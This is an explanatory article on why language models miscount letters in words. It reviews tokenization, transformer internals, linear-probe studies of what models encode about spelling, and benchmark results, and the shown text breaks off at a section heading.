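# Letter counting in language models: what is encoded inside, and why the output is still wrong

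## How a model receives a word, and how often it miscounts letters

Letter counting means finding how many times a given letter occurs in a word. A one-line program does it without error, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have long done it badly. Since 2024, the usual example has been the question "How many r's are in strawberry?", which many models answered with "two".

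Miscounting letters matters little in practice, since a model with access to a code interpreter can count them with a one-line program. Researchers study the failure because a simple classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers the model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer) often recovers the right count, even when the model then prints a wrong one. Explaining this mismatch requires knowing where in the model a word's spelling and a letter count could be encoded, and what turns either into a printed digit.

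### From the question to a probability

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or a piece of a word, and gives the model an ID number for each. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o turns "How many R's are in strawberry?" into eight tokens: 5299 ("How"), 1991 (" many"), 460 (" R"), 885 ("'s"), 553 (" are"), 306 (" in"), 101830 (" strawberry") and 30 ("?"). The number 101830 stands for the whole word "strawberry" and the space before it. It is only a position in the tokenizer's list of tokens, so the number itself doesn't show that the word contains three r's.

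Tokenizers group characters into tokens to save computation. A model writes one token at a time, and each token requires a full run of the model. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short reply that takes 6 predictions in GPT-4o's tokens and would take 25 in letters. The tradeoff is that the model has to choose from a longer list at every step, about 200,000 entries for GPT-4o. Frequent character sequences get their own entry, so "measurement" is one token, while "organizing" is split into "organ" and "izing". Rarer words break into more pieces, often at points where a dictionary wouldn't divide them. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4 splits "undeclared" into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

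The model first looks up each token's embedding, a stored vector that is typically a few thousand numbers long. Training sets the embeddings along with the model's other weights, so they can hold information about spelling that the token's identity number lacks. In practice, they do hold some of a word's spelling.

From then on the model keeps one vector at every token position, and a stack of layers modifies it. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Its MLP block transforms the vector at each position on its own, without looking at other positions. Both add their output to what is already there:

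x ← x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Layers only add to the vector at a position, so whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Researchers therefore picture the vector as a channel running through the model, and they call it the residual stream.

Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. In the strawberry question, the letter comes before the word, so attention heads at " strawberry" can copy in the letter being asked about. The word position is the position, or positions, of the tokens that make up the queried word. The answer position is the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Information about r's at the word position can affect the answer only if attention heads carry it, or something computed from it, to the answer position.

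After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the answer position (it rescales the vector to a standard size) and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. The product of a token's row w(t) with the final vector h is a single number, the token's logit:

L(t) = w(t) · h

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(L(t)) / Σ exp(L(s)), summing over every token s in the list

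The denominator is the same for all tokens, so the odds between two answers depend only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "3" is one unit higher than the logit for "2", "3" is about 2.7 times as probable. The right answer can therefore lose because its own logit falls, or because a rival's rises while its own stays the same.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. The model itself stays fixed during this training, and only the probe changes. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, use the simplest form in their study of letter counting:

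z = Wh

Here h is the vector from one position at one layer, W is a matrix with one row for each possible count, and z is the resulting list of scores. The probe predicts the count with the highest score. Researchers train W on words whose counts they know, then test the probe on other words. If it predicts the counts for those words well, the count is decodable.

As a toy example, suppose each vector has only two numbers, and training has given the probe the rows (3, 0) for one, (2, 2) for two and (0, 3) for three. A word with the vector (1, 4) gets the scores 3, 10 and 12, so the probe predicts three. The vector (3, 3) gets 9, 12 and 9, so the prediction is two, and (4, 1) gets 12, 10 and 3, so the prediction is one.

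The unembedding matrix also multiplies its rows by the vector, but those rows were trained to predict text in general, not fitted to letter counts. Suppose the rows are (2, 1) for the token "1", (1, 1) for "2" and (0, 1) for "3". The vector (1, 4) then yields the logits 6, 5 and 4, so the model prints "1", although the probe recovers three from the same vector. With these rows, the model would also print "1" for the other two words. The difference between what a probe recovers and what the model outputs is called the representation-output gap. In real models the comparison is usually less direct, because the probe may use a different layer or position from the one that produces the answer.

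### One step, or letter by letter

Each run through a model's layers produces one set of probabilities for the next token. If the model has to give the number immediately, any counting has to happen within that run. The model can instead spell out "strawberry" letter by letter before it answers. Each letter it writes becomes a separate token in the input to the next run, so by the time the model reaches the number, the three r's are at separate positions where attention heads can pick them out, rather than only inside a larger token.

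Reasoning models, which generate working text before they reply, often spell out a word without being asked. Opper, an AI vendor, polled six models on how many r's are in "strawberry". Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word out with hyphens, numbered the r's and voted for three. GPT-5.2 also reached three in its reasoning but voted for something else, which illustrates that a correct written count need not reach the final answer. One question in a vendor's poll is too little to measure how often models miscount.

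A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of answer it measures. Experiments on the internal mechanism measure one-step answers. Datta and colleagues have the model continue a sentence such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", run it once, and take the most probable next token as its answer. Most of the benchmark figures below come from prompts that ask for only the result, which restricts a model without a reasoning phase in nearly the same way.

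### How often models miscount

On the strictest test, small and mid-sized models do little better than guessing. Datta and colleagues generated 10,000 prompts in which the right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and ran them through base and instruction-tuned models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random choice, and around 40% for the instruction-tuned versions. The models' answers depended little on the word. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three digits.

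The largest benchmark of the task found fewer errors. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a text corpus, asked seven models questions about them, and told the models to reply with only the final number. The models averaged 77.34% accuracy when counting occurrences of a single letter. The table gives each model's accuracy and the correlation between a correct answer and three properties of the item.

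| Model | Letter-count accuracy | Correlation with true count | Correlation with word length | Correlation with number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.45% | −0.340 | −0.099 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.54% | −0.359 | −0.194 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.21% | −0.478 | −0.242 | −0.035 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.11% | −0.228 | −0.201 | −0.067 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.52% | −0.205 | −0.125 | −0.025 |
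| Mistral-7B | 71.65% | −0.531 | −0.240 | −0.106 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.90% | −0.011 | −0.364 | −0.099 |
| Average | 77.34% | −0.307 | −0.209 | −0.048 |

Mistral-7B scores about twice as high as the largest models in the study by Datta and colleagues, though it is no larger. This is probably partly because the two tests are made up differently. Uzan and Pinter balanced their strings by length but do not mention balancing them by the true count. Most letters in a string of ten characters or fewer occur only once, so a model that tends to answer "1" would be right much of the time. Uzan and Pinter also found that models tended to undercount on this task, and that Mistral-7B's errors depended more strongly on the true count than any other model's. Both findings fit this explanation. An accuracy of 70% or 80% on an unbalanced set is therefore weak evidence that a model counts.

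GPT-4o's figure is harder to explain away, and a separate test gave a similar result. Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count the r's in each of 7,790 English words, spread evenly across word lengths. It was wrong on 1,188 of them, or 15.25%. The error rate was 12.98% for the letter a and 11.77% for m. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, writes that most models of the 2024 generation got letter counts wrong about half the time. In the controlled tests, the large models of the period had lower error rates than that, while small models had higher ones on balanced items.

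Letter counting is the easiest task in CharBench. On the other tasks, average accuracy was 47.96% for counting the different characters in a string, 43.64% for locating a letter's first occurrence and 32.37% for locating its last.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do better on related tasks. In October 2026, Larni and colleagues reported results for eight open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, some with an optional "thinking" mode. Their counting task asks for the total number of characters in a string, not the occurrences of one letter, so its figures cannot be compared directly with CharBench's. With four worked examples in the prompt and no thinking, the Qwen3.5 models scored 69.8% on this task at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Several of the eight models also scored close to perfect on whether a string contains a given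 letter.

Thinking did not reliably improve accuracy. Given four examples, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes with 95.2% accuracy without thinking and 88.6% with it. All the models did poorly when asked to return the characters between two given offsets in a text of 200 to 500 words. The best score with four examples was 6.75%.

Press evidence on the closed models of 2026 is anecdotal. TechRadar (2026) reported that ChatGPT's official account announced on 28 April that "At long last" it could count the r's in "strawberry", and that users soon found it failing on "cranberry". In June, Yank-Jacobs described Google's AI Overview still finding P's in "Google". A fix that works for "strawberry" but not for "cranberry" would suggest a memorised answer, but a few screenshots cannot establish that or provide an error rate.

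### Which words go wrong

In CharBench, the way a tokenizer splits a word barely predicts whether a model will count its letters correctly. This weakens the common explanation that models miscount mainly because they receive pieces of words and cannot see the letters. The average correlation between a correct answer and the number of tokens in the word is −0.048, and for GPT-4o it is practically zero. The correlation is slightly stronger for the number of characters per token (−0.136), and stronger still for word length (−0.209) and the true count (−0.307). Models fail more often when there are more occurrences to count, although the true count accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

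Llama-3.3-70B is the exception, as its accuracy hardly varies with the true count and word length is the best predictor of its errors. Uzan and Pinter found negligible overlap between different models' letter-counting errors. Low error rates lead to low overlap anyway, but the result is still evidence against a shared set of words that are hard for all models.

How a word is split into tokens matters more when the question is about a letter's position. GPT-4o's accuracy at finding a letter's first or last occurrence falls as the token containing that letter gets longer (correlations of −0.245 and −0.259), and no other property measured predicts its errors better. A model can evidently identify that a token contains two r's more easily than it can locate them.

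Larni and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. With no examples in the prompt and no thinking, accuracy on the length of English words fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six tokens or more. With thinking, it fell from 100% to 75%. Many of the wrong answers were off by one. Gemma4-31B counted eleven letters instead of ten in "undeclared", and fourteen instead of thirteen in "osphresiology", which its tokenizer splits into "osph", "res" and "iology".

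The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Words of six tokens are nearly always long, and the correct answer on this task is the word's length, so the number of tokens, the length and the true count all rise together. The drop from 97.7% to 46.2% therefore doesn't show which of them is responsible. The random strings in the same benchmark allow a better comparison, because they match the English words in length but break into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2. Across all tasks and settings, 25 comparisons between the two kinds of input showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. So at equal length, more and shorter tokens seem to help somewhat. Tokenisation does make letters harder to access, but the number of tokens is a poor guide to which letter counts will be wrong.

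Language models can spell, which is another problem for the view that they simply lack the letters. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models of about 7 billion parameters three examples of words written out with spaces, then a new single token of at least five letters to spell. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of nearly 20,000 tokens entirely correctly, while Amber-6.7B, the weakest of the four, managed 58.86%. According to the summary by Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) in *Character Information in Language Models*, an early benchmark called CUTE (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) found that models could spell their tokens but often failed to use that knowledge to manipulate text. But spelling out proceeds letter by letter, and a model could have learned it as a writing routine without being able to use the same information within a single step.

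### From the gap to a diagnosis

Probes take this contrast inside the model, and Datta and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from it. They hold that the models have enough capacity to represent the count, and that what fails is a habit acquired in training, by which the last layers push a simpler answer over the right one. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The right count is decodable from the model's activations.
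2. The model's output is wrong.
3. What is decodable is available to the model.
4. Later processing loses the count or overrides it.

The fault therefore lies in computation (what the model's trained weights do with what it represents) rather than capacity (whether a model of its size can represent and work out the count at all). This means the same model should be able to count with somewhat different weights, whereas a capacity limit would call for a larger model or a different design.

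The second premise is secure for the models in question when they answer in one step. The first has good support, but the size of the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy depends on the experiment. Datta and colleagues report probe accuracies above 80% in most layers at the last token of the word, compared with answer accuracy near 33%. Acharya and colleagues tested 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters on two counting tasks, which they had rebuilt so that cues such as word length no longer revealed the answer. With three worked examples in the prompt, a probe at the answer position was about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answer. Both studies find the gap that the argument depends on, but a gap of 10 points needs much less explanation than one of nearly 50.

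The argument then depends on the third premise, where "available" can mean two things. In the weak sense, the count is available if it is present in a vector that later layers receive, and a successful probe comes close to proving that. In the strong sense, the model's own weights must also respond to the count, so that a different count in that vector would lead to a different answer. A probe cannot show this, because the researcher fits its rows to the count using many labelled words, and the model never had that training. Acharya and colleagues similarly point out that their probe had hundreds of labelled examples while the model had three, so the gap in their result is not a calibrated measure of unused capacity.

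The fourth premise combines two different claims. A count is lost if it never reaches the answer position intact, and overridden if it does but late layers then raise the logit of some other digit. Datta and colleagues report signs of both, finding lower probe accuracy at the answer position than at the word and a push towards wrong digits in the last layers. But a push towards "1" overrides the count only if the count was affecting the logits, and a model that favours "1" regardless of the word would show the same push.

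## What a token's representation holds about its spelling

To count the r's in "strawberry" in one step, a model has to get the word's spelling from the token's embedding or from what later layers add to it. Researchers have probed both for letters but disagree about how much of the spelling is in the embedding.

### Letters in the embedding

*Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) trained a small network to write out a token's letters from its embedding alone, using 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary for training and 1,000 others for testing. The network spelled 32.9% of the test tokens exactly from GPT2-Medium's embeddings and 31.8% from RoBERTa-Large's. Both models have about 350 million parameters. When the embeddings were replaced with random vectors, the network spelled none of the test tokens exactly.

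Some of this success came from related words. A probe that has learned to spell "dog" from its embedding needs little more to spell "dogs". Itzhak and Levy therefore removed from the training set the 20 tokens most similar to each test token, along with any that shared its dictionary form. The share of tokens spelled exactly fell to 16.5% for GPT2-Medium and 17.7% for RoBERTa-Large. Most of the remaining errors overlapped heavily with the right answer, such as "Redd" for "Reed" and "breach" for "break", so an embedding often holds much of a token's spelling but not every letter.

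Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, asked the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter at all. They trained a separate probe for each letter, on sets in which half the tokens contained that letter. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they reported an average F1 score of 93.7, against 48.4 for random embeddings. F1 is close to accuracy here, and guessing would score about 50.

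That average is probably too high. In the same study's breakdown by letter, only the rare letters j, w, x, q and z score above 93, while u, a, o and e score between 83 and 86. Sato and Sasano (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* that the published averages match the results for the letter z alone. They measured GPT-J again over the whole alphabet and got an accuracy of 88.0%. Because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, they also matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, and accuracy fell to 84.0%.

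An accuracy of 84% is still far above chance. But letter presence is only part of what a model needs for counting, because knowing that "strawberry" contains an r is not enough to determine whether it has one r or three.

### How a model learns letters it never sees

Training text gives a model several kinds of indirect evidence about spelling. One is that tokenizers split the same word in different ways. GPT tokenizers treat "dictionary" as one token when a space precedes it and as "d" and "ictionary" when none does. They split the plural into "diction" and "aries" when it follows a space, and the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". All these forms occur in similar contexts, so a model predicts text better if it relates them to one another. Kaushal and Mahowald argue that learning the letters is a more general way to do this than memorising each pair of related forms. They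 estimated that a long word like "dictionary" appears in over 200 different tokenisations in a large sample of text, counting inflected forms and misspellings.

To test this idea, they trained simple word embeddings on text after re-splitting a share of the words at random. With the ordinary tokenizer, the letter probe scored 63.2. Re-splitting 5% of the words raised the score to 66.0, while re-splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3, probably because each token then became too rare in their small corpus. The effect is modest but in the predicted direction.

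A token's part of speech is also evidence about its letters. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so if a model represents a token as an adverb, that is good evidence that the token contains a y. Such evidence is of limited use by itself. When Kaushal and Mahowald gave the probe only grammatical features and name categories, its best average score was 61.2.

Some text spells words out directly, as in "t h e", especially word lists and spelling lessons. If such text were the main source of a model's spelling knowledge, the most frequent tokens should be the easiest to probe, because they would be spelled out most often. Kaushal and Mahowald found slightly better results for rare tokens in GPT-J, but Itzhak and Levy found better results for frequent ones in RoBERTa-Large. Rhymes could also help, since verse puts words with similar endings in predictable places, but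 neither study measured their effect.

Sato and Sasano compared several of these factors by training copies of a small model, nanoGPT, on altered text. For a model trained on ordinary English with a standard tokenizer, their length-matched letter probe reached 66.7% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When each whole word was a single token, so that overlapping pieces could not help, the probe still reached 61.2%. They also replaced every vocabulary item with a fixed random string, which preserves grammar and meaning but removes their connection to spelling. Accuracy in the whole-word version then fell to 50.0%.

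Part of that connection is between letters and meaning. Many words in "sl" involve sliding (slip, slide, slope), and many in "gr" involve gripping (grab, grasp, grip). When Sato and Sasano split the probe's training and test sets so that no such letter pair appeared in both, accuracy dropped by 3.4 to 3.9 points. Stripping inflections such as "-ed" from the model's training text lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and stripping suffixes such as "-ly" as well brought the drop to 3.9.

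Tokenization also gives a model information about letters. A standard tokenizer builds tokens by merging neighbouring characters in a fixed order of priority, so where a token ends depends on the letters on both sides. A token's usual neighbours therefore carry information about its letters, even in meaningless text. When Sato and Sasano replaced every letter of the corpus at random, the probe still reached 58.2% with a standard tokenizer, compared with 50.0% without one.

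English spelling adds further constraints; for example, "ck" rarely starts a word. To isolate them, Sato and Sasano cut words mechanically into groups of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Probe accuracy was 80.3% for pieces from inside a word, where the preceding piece limits what can follow, and 50.1% for pieces that start a word. With a standard tokenizer, accuracy was 75.3% for short tokens that start a word.

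These differences of 25 to 30 points are much larger than the 3 or 4 points for meaning and grammar, but they come from tokens of at most three letters, which are easier to probe. nanoGPT is also tiny by current standards, so larger models may rely on other cues, including text that spells words out. The identified cues all concern which letters a token contains and which are next to each other. Few of them would teach a model how many times a letter occurs.

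Giving a model more spelling information than it learns in ordinary training may do little to improve its text prediction. Itzhak and Levy started training a RoBERTa-Large model with embeddings that already encoded spelling, and after 1,000 steps its prediction error was within 0.01 of that of the same model with ordinary starting embeddings. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), however, reports consistent gains from spelling-enriched embeddings across model sizes and standard benchmarks.

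### Why spelling a word is easier than naming its fifth letter

Hiraoka and Inui studied models that spelled far better than any probe on an embedding, and searched layer by layer for where the models get the letters.

They began with the embedding, training a separate probe for each of a token's first five letters. A linear probe failed to extract the letters, so they used a small three-layer neural network. For LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it identified the first letter with over 80% accuracy and did worse with each letter after that. For Amber-6.7B, which has a much smaller vocabulary, it did poorly even on the first letter. The models' own spelling declined much less, and all four still got the fifth letter right more than 70% of the time. The models' output was better than the probe's, the opposite of the gap in letter counting.

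Hiraoka and Inui also applied the same kind of probe while the model was writing a spelling. To look for the "k" in "token", they gave the model the word followed by "t o" and read the vector at the "o", where the model predicts the next letter. In early layers the probe was sometimes right. In most of the models its accuracy then dipped before rising sharply at a point they call the breakthrough. In LLaMA3-8B this came about 45% of the way through the layers. By the last layers the probe was nearly perfect at every letter position. In three of the four models, the breakthrough came at the layer with the most attention to the word being spelled, which suggests that attention heads fetch spelling information from the word position there.

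They conclude that embeddings lack most letters after the first and that later layers reconstruct them. The results support a narrower claim, that embeddings don't encode most of these letters in a regular way that carries over from one token to another. A probe tested on new tokens can only find letters encoded that way. Only the embedding identifies which word to spell, so the correct letters must follow from the embedding together with the model's weights. If the weights store spellings token by token, like entries in a lookup table, the probe would miss them. The probe's high accuracy in the last layers is unsurprising, because at that position the model is about to output the letter that the probe predicts. This accuracy shows where a letter becomes ready for output, which may not be where the model stores it.

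The same experiments help explain why a model can write out "language" but fail to name its fifth letter. When the model has already written "l a n g", those letters mark its place in the word and make a "u" likely. When asked directly for the fifth letter, it has to locate the "u" within one run, without those letters to guide it. Hiraoka and Inui found some support for this difference when they switched off the 100 most influential neurons (single units inside the MLP blocks) for each letter position in LLaMA3-8B. Accuracy dropped modestly for the first two letters and more from the third onwards, which they interpret as a sign that later letters are predicted from context. In their view, spelling out is a learned task, and success at it does not carry over to other uses of the same letters.

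A result from Acharya and colleagues fits this explanation. When they asked models for the letter at a given place in a word, a linear probe at the answer position did hardly better than the model. On average, the probe did 2.9 percentage points better in their three smallest models and 0.4 points worse in the three largest. So when these models fail to name a letter by its position, the probe usually can't find it either. In letter counting, however, the probe still does better than the model.

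### Words that span several tokens

Hiraoka and Inui tested only single tokens. When a tokenizer splits a word, its letters are initially spread across several positions, and the early layers combine the pieces at the last position.

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by cutting single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". In Llama2-7B, the vector at the last piece became similar to the embedding of the intact word. At layer 15, the intact word was the closest match in the vocabulary for more than 80% of the words. When words had typos instead of artificial cuts, the model matched about 40% of them to the correctly spelled word.

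Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run. They took the vector at a word's last token and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B wrote the whole original word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of words, no layer's vector produced the word.

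Models seem to assemble a multi-token word in two steps. In the first two layers, attention heads at the word's last token collect information from its earlier tokens, and MLP blocks then add a representation of the whole word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) places both steps in layer 1 of Llama2-7B for English words.

When a model combines several tokens into a word, the individual tokens become harder to read from its representations. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to identify the token at a position and the tokens just before it. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At the last token of words split like this, the probes' accuracy dropped steeply within the first layers, both for that token and for the earlier ones.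 They found the same pattern in Llama-3-8b and call it erasure.

"Erasure" may be too strong a word, though. Kaplan and colleagues showed that Llama2-7B could often reproduce every piece of a word from the word's last vector alone, so that vector still held the information in a form the model could use. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing.

### What the word stores and what the question adds

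A probe at the answer position can succeed either because the property was already stored with the word or because the model worked it out in response to the prompt. Acharya and colleagues separated these possibilities by running the same probe on two kinds of prompt. One asks a question, such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is", and the other only mentions the word, as in "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." In the second kind, they probed the word's own tokens, which have received information only from the words before them and so cannot reflect any question.

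They did this for all 16 models, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eleven tasks about English words of three to nine letters. They applied a linear probe to 12 layers of each model, and no word appeared in both its training and test sets. They compared the probe's accuracy with a nuisance floor, the best accuracy possible using only simple facts such as the word's length and the set of letters in it. The table gives averages over the 16 models, in percentage points above that floor, with no worked examples in the prompt.

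| Property | Nuisance floor | Word's tokens, no question | End of sentence, no question | Answer position, with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 45.7% | +50.8 | +43.6 | +53.7 |
| Last letter | 54.7% | +31.4 | +11.5 | +35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 44.2% | +16.5 | +8.4 | +28.3 |
| Word length | 36.3% | +0.3 | +2.9 | +19.3 |

In every model, the word's tokens encoded its first letter, last letter and most frequent letter above the floor. About 70% of this signal was already in the embedding (73% for the last letter, 82% for the most frequent letter and a little over half for the first). The signal did not grow reliably with model size. Its correlation with size was positive for the last letter (0.47), but not statistically significant with only 16 models, and slightly negative for the other two properties.

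Asking the question added a second signal that, unlike the first, grew with model size. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the difference between the two prompts at their final positions widened by 12.6 points for the last letter and 19.2 for the most frequent one. All of this growth came from the second half of the network. At about 10% of the depth, the probe found the last letter with similar accuracy in models of every size, probably because attention heads had copied spelling information from the word to the answer position right after it.

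In small models, the answer position held less information about the word's spelling than the word's own tokens did. Qwen3-0.6B's probe accuracy for the last letter was 25.7 points above the floor at the answer position and 30.7 at the word. In larger models the order reversed. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 43.4 points above the floor at the answer position and 34.4 at the word. The signal was also fairly specific to the question asked. About 70% of the question's effect on the last-letter signal depended on asking for the last letter, while asking about some other property of the word's characters contributed 8%.

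Placing the question before the word made the last letter easier to decode at the word's own tokens. Changing the opening from "The word" to "In the word" had an effect of similar size. A follow-up with criteria fixed in advance ruled out the initial interpretation that the model was preparing its answer at those tokens.

### How much is in the embedding

The 70% figure seems to contradict Hiraoka and Inui, who found little beyond the first letter in the embedding and could extract nothing useful with a linear probe. Part of the conflict arises because the figure is a share of the above-floor signal that a linear probe finds at the word, not of the spelling itself. For the last letter, it corresponds to an accuracy of about 78% from the embedding, compared with 86% from the better layers.

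The two studies also tested different letters. Hiraoka and Inui probed for the first five letters, most of which are in the middle of the word. Acharya and colleagues probed at the word's tokens for the first, last and most frequent letters. English endings are closely tied to grammar, so the last letter is probably one of the easier letters to predict from an embedding.

The difference may be even larger, because in the later study Acharya and colleagues kept each test word out of the training set, but not its tokens. If a training word ends in the token "izing", a probe can learn that this token goes with a final "g" and give the right answer for any new word ending in the same token, without decoding any letters. Single-token words do not have this problem, but Acharya and colleagues do not report results for them separately. They also did not split the data by token, which would show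 how much of the 73% remains without this shortcut.

On current evidence, the embedding encodes a token's spelling only partially and unevenly, most strongly at the start and probably at the end. In both studies, letters in the middle of a word were hard to read from the embedding with a probe that had to generalise to new words, but this does not establish that those letters are absent from it.

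### Three readings of the late signal

Acharya and colleagues give three possible reasons why the answer position of a large model holds more information than the word's own tokens do, but they cannot distinguish between them with their measurements.

The model may be combining information from the word's tokens. That could explain the growth for the most frequent letter, which can depend on all of them. It is a less convincing explanation for the last letter, which shows the same growth even though it always lies in the last token.

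The question may instead cause the model to compute new information. Word length is the best candidate, since a linear probe recovers almost none of it at the word but a good deal at the answer position. With three worked examples in the prompt, the probe's accuracy at the answer position rose to 38.3 points above the floor.

The late layers may instead only be changing the format, so that a linear probe can read what was already present in a more complicated form. That form could be the model's own probabilities for the possible answers, but a test of the output layer's rows checks this only at the final layer. It is plausible that a linear probe would miss information that is present, because a nonlinear probe found letters in Hiraoka and Inui's embeddings where a linear one failed. Acharya and colleagues did not try nonlinear probes at the word, so they could have underestimated what it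 stores.

Letter counts did not clearly follow the same pattern. After Acharya and colleagues removed shortcuts from the counting task, the effect of asking for the count no longer grew significantly with model size, and about half of the signal above the floor was present when a sentence only mentioned the word and the letter.

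## What it means to recover a letter count with a probe

A word's last letter depends only on the word, so a model can store it with the word before any question arrives. A letter count also depends on which letter the question names. The claim that a model "encodes the answer" to a counting question can therefore mean several things:

- The activations contain the word's letters, from which a further step could produce a count.
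- The activations contain a count for every letter of the alphabet.
- The activations at the answer position contain the count for the letter in the question (the requested count).

The model needs the requested count to print the right digit. A probe that finds the letters, or the counts for all letters, does not show that the requested count is there too. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), which probes models while they write out their reasoning, similarly argues that a probe's accuracy describes one target at one position, not "the answer" in general.

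*SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that depend on the characters inside tokens, includes a probe that predicts how often each letter occurs in a string. The probe is applied at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and uses the vector at the string's last token. Its targets don't depend on which letter a user might ask about.

### Who picks the letter

Suppose a model represents "strawberry" as the sum of one vector for each of its letters:

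h = v(s) + v(t) + v(r) + v(a) + v(w) + v(b) + v(e) + v(r) + v(r) + v(y)

Suppose also that every letter vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The product of v(r) with itself is then 1, and its product with any other letter's vector is 0. Multiplying v(r) by the whole sum gives

v(r) · h = 3

A probe with the weights v(r) recovers the right count, although the model in this example has done no counting beyond adding up letters. The model's vector h would be the same if the question were about s, and the r-probe would still give 3. The researcher chose r by training the probe on counts of r.

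The model has to make that choice itself, from the prompt. In this example it needs to compute q · h, where q is the vector for the letter named in the question. Both q and h change from prompt to prompt, so applying one fixed set of weights to h cannot give q · h for every prompt.

Giving a linear regression the word's vector and the letter's vector side by side doesn't solve the problem. Its prediction is always one number for the word plus one number for the letter, so its predictions for r in "strawberry" and s in "process" must add up to the same total as its predictions for s in "strawberry" and r in "process". "Strawberry" has three r's and one s, and "process" has one r and two s's. The true totals are therefore 5 and 2, so at least one of the four predictions must be wrong. A transformer can learn to select the letter because its attention heads and MLP blocks are not linear, but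 a probe trained on a single letter gives no evidence that it has.

### One probe per letter

Datta and colleagues took the words for their counting task from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, and Wiktionary. They put each word and letter into one of five sentence templates, such as "Counting the letter i in distribution gives". The three correct answers were equally common. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers evenly, and either pattern is enough to produce an accuracy near 33% without any counting.

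These habits probably also explain the differences Datta and colleagues found between kinds of item. Qwen and Gemma models did worse on vowels than on consonants, on words with more tokens, and on letters at the start or end of a word than on letters in the middle. Llama models stayed near chance throughout. A model that always answers "1" is right only when the letter occurs once. A letter that both starts and ends a word occurs at least twice, so the model gets all of those items wrong. Vowels recur more often than most consonants, and words with more tokens tend to be longer and have more repeated letters. These differences therefore give little evidence that any of these properties makes counting harder.

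Datta and colleagues built a separate probe dataset for each letter, with 1,000 words that don't contain the letter, 1,000 that contain it once, 1,000 that contain it twice, and so on up to the highest count for which they could find 1,000 words. They then trained linear probes at every layer and averaged the results over all letters.

In Qwen2.5-3B, probe scores depended on which count the probe predicted and which token it read. Probes that predicted the count within an individual token scored above 90% in the early layers. Probes that predicted the count for the whole word stayed above 80% when they read the word's last token, but below 80% when they read the last token of the prompt, which is the answer position.

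Datta and colleagues interpret the drop at the answer position as a moderate loss of information between the word and that position. This is plausible because both probes have the same target. The difference between 90% for tokens and 80% for whole words is harder to interpret, because whole words are longer and can contain the letter more times.

Even the result at the answer position does not show that the model has selected the requested count. Each probe there is also trained for one letter, using only prompts that ask about that letter. If attention heads copied the sum of letter vectors to the answer position, the r-probe would succeed there just as it does at the word. Applying the r-probe to prompts that ask about s could distinguish these cases. If it still recovers the number of r's, the answer position contains information about letters in general. Training a probe on prompts about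 some letters and testing it on prompts about others would test more directly whether the requested count has the same form whichever letter is requested.

The averages also combine tasks of different difficulty. Few words contain two q's, so the q-probe probably had to choose only between zero and one, where guessing is right 50% of the time. A common letter such as e has more possible counts, so its chance level is lower. Datta and colleagues report that most letters reach high accuracy by the middle layers, so a few easy letters don't explain the whole result. But they give no chance level for the probes, so the probes' 80% accuracy is hard to compare with the 33% accuracy of the model's answers.

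### Memorised words and control tasks

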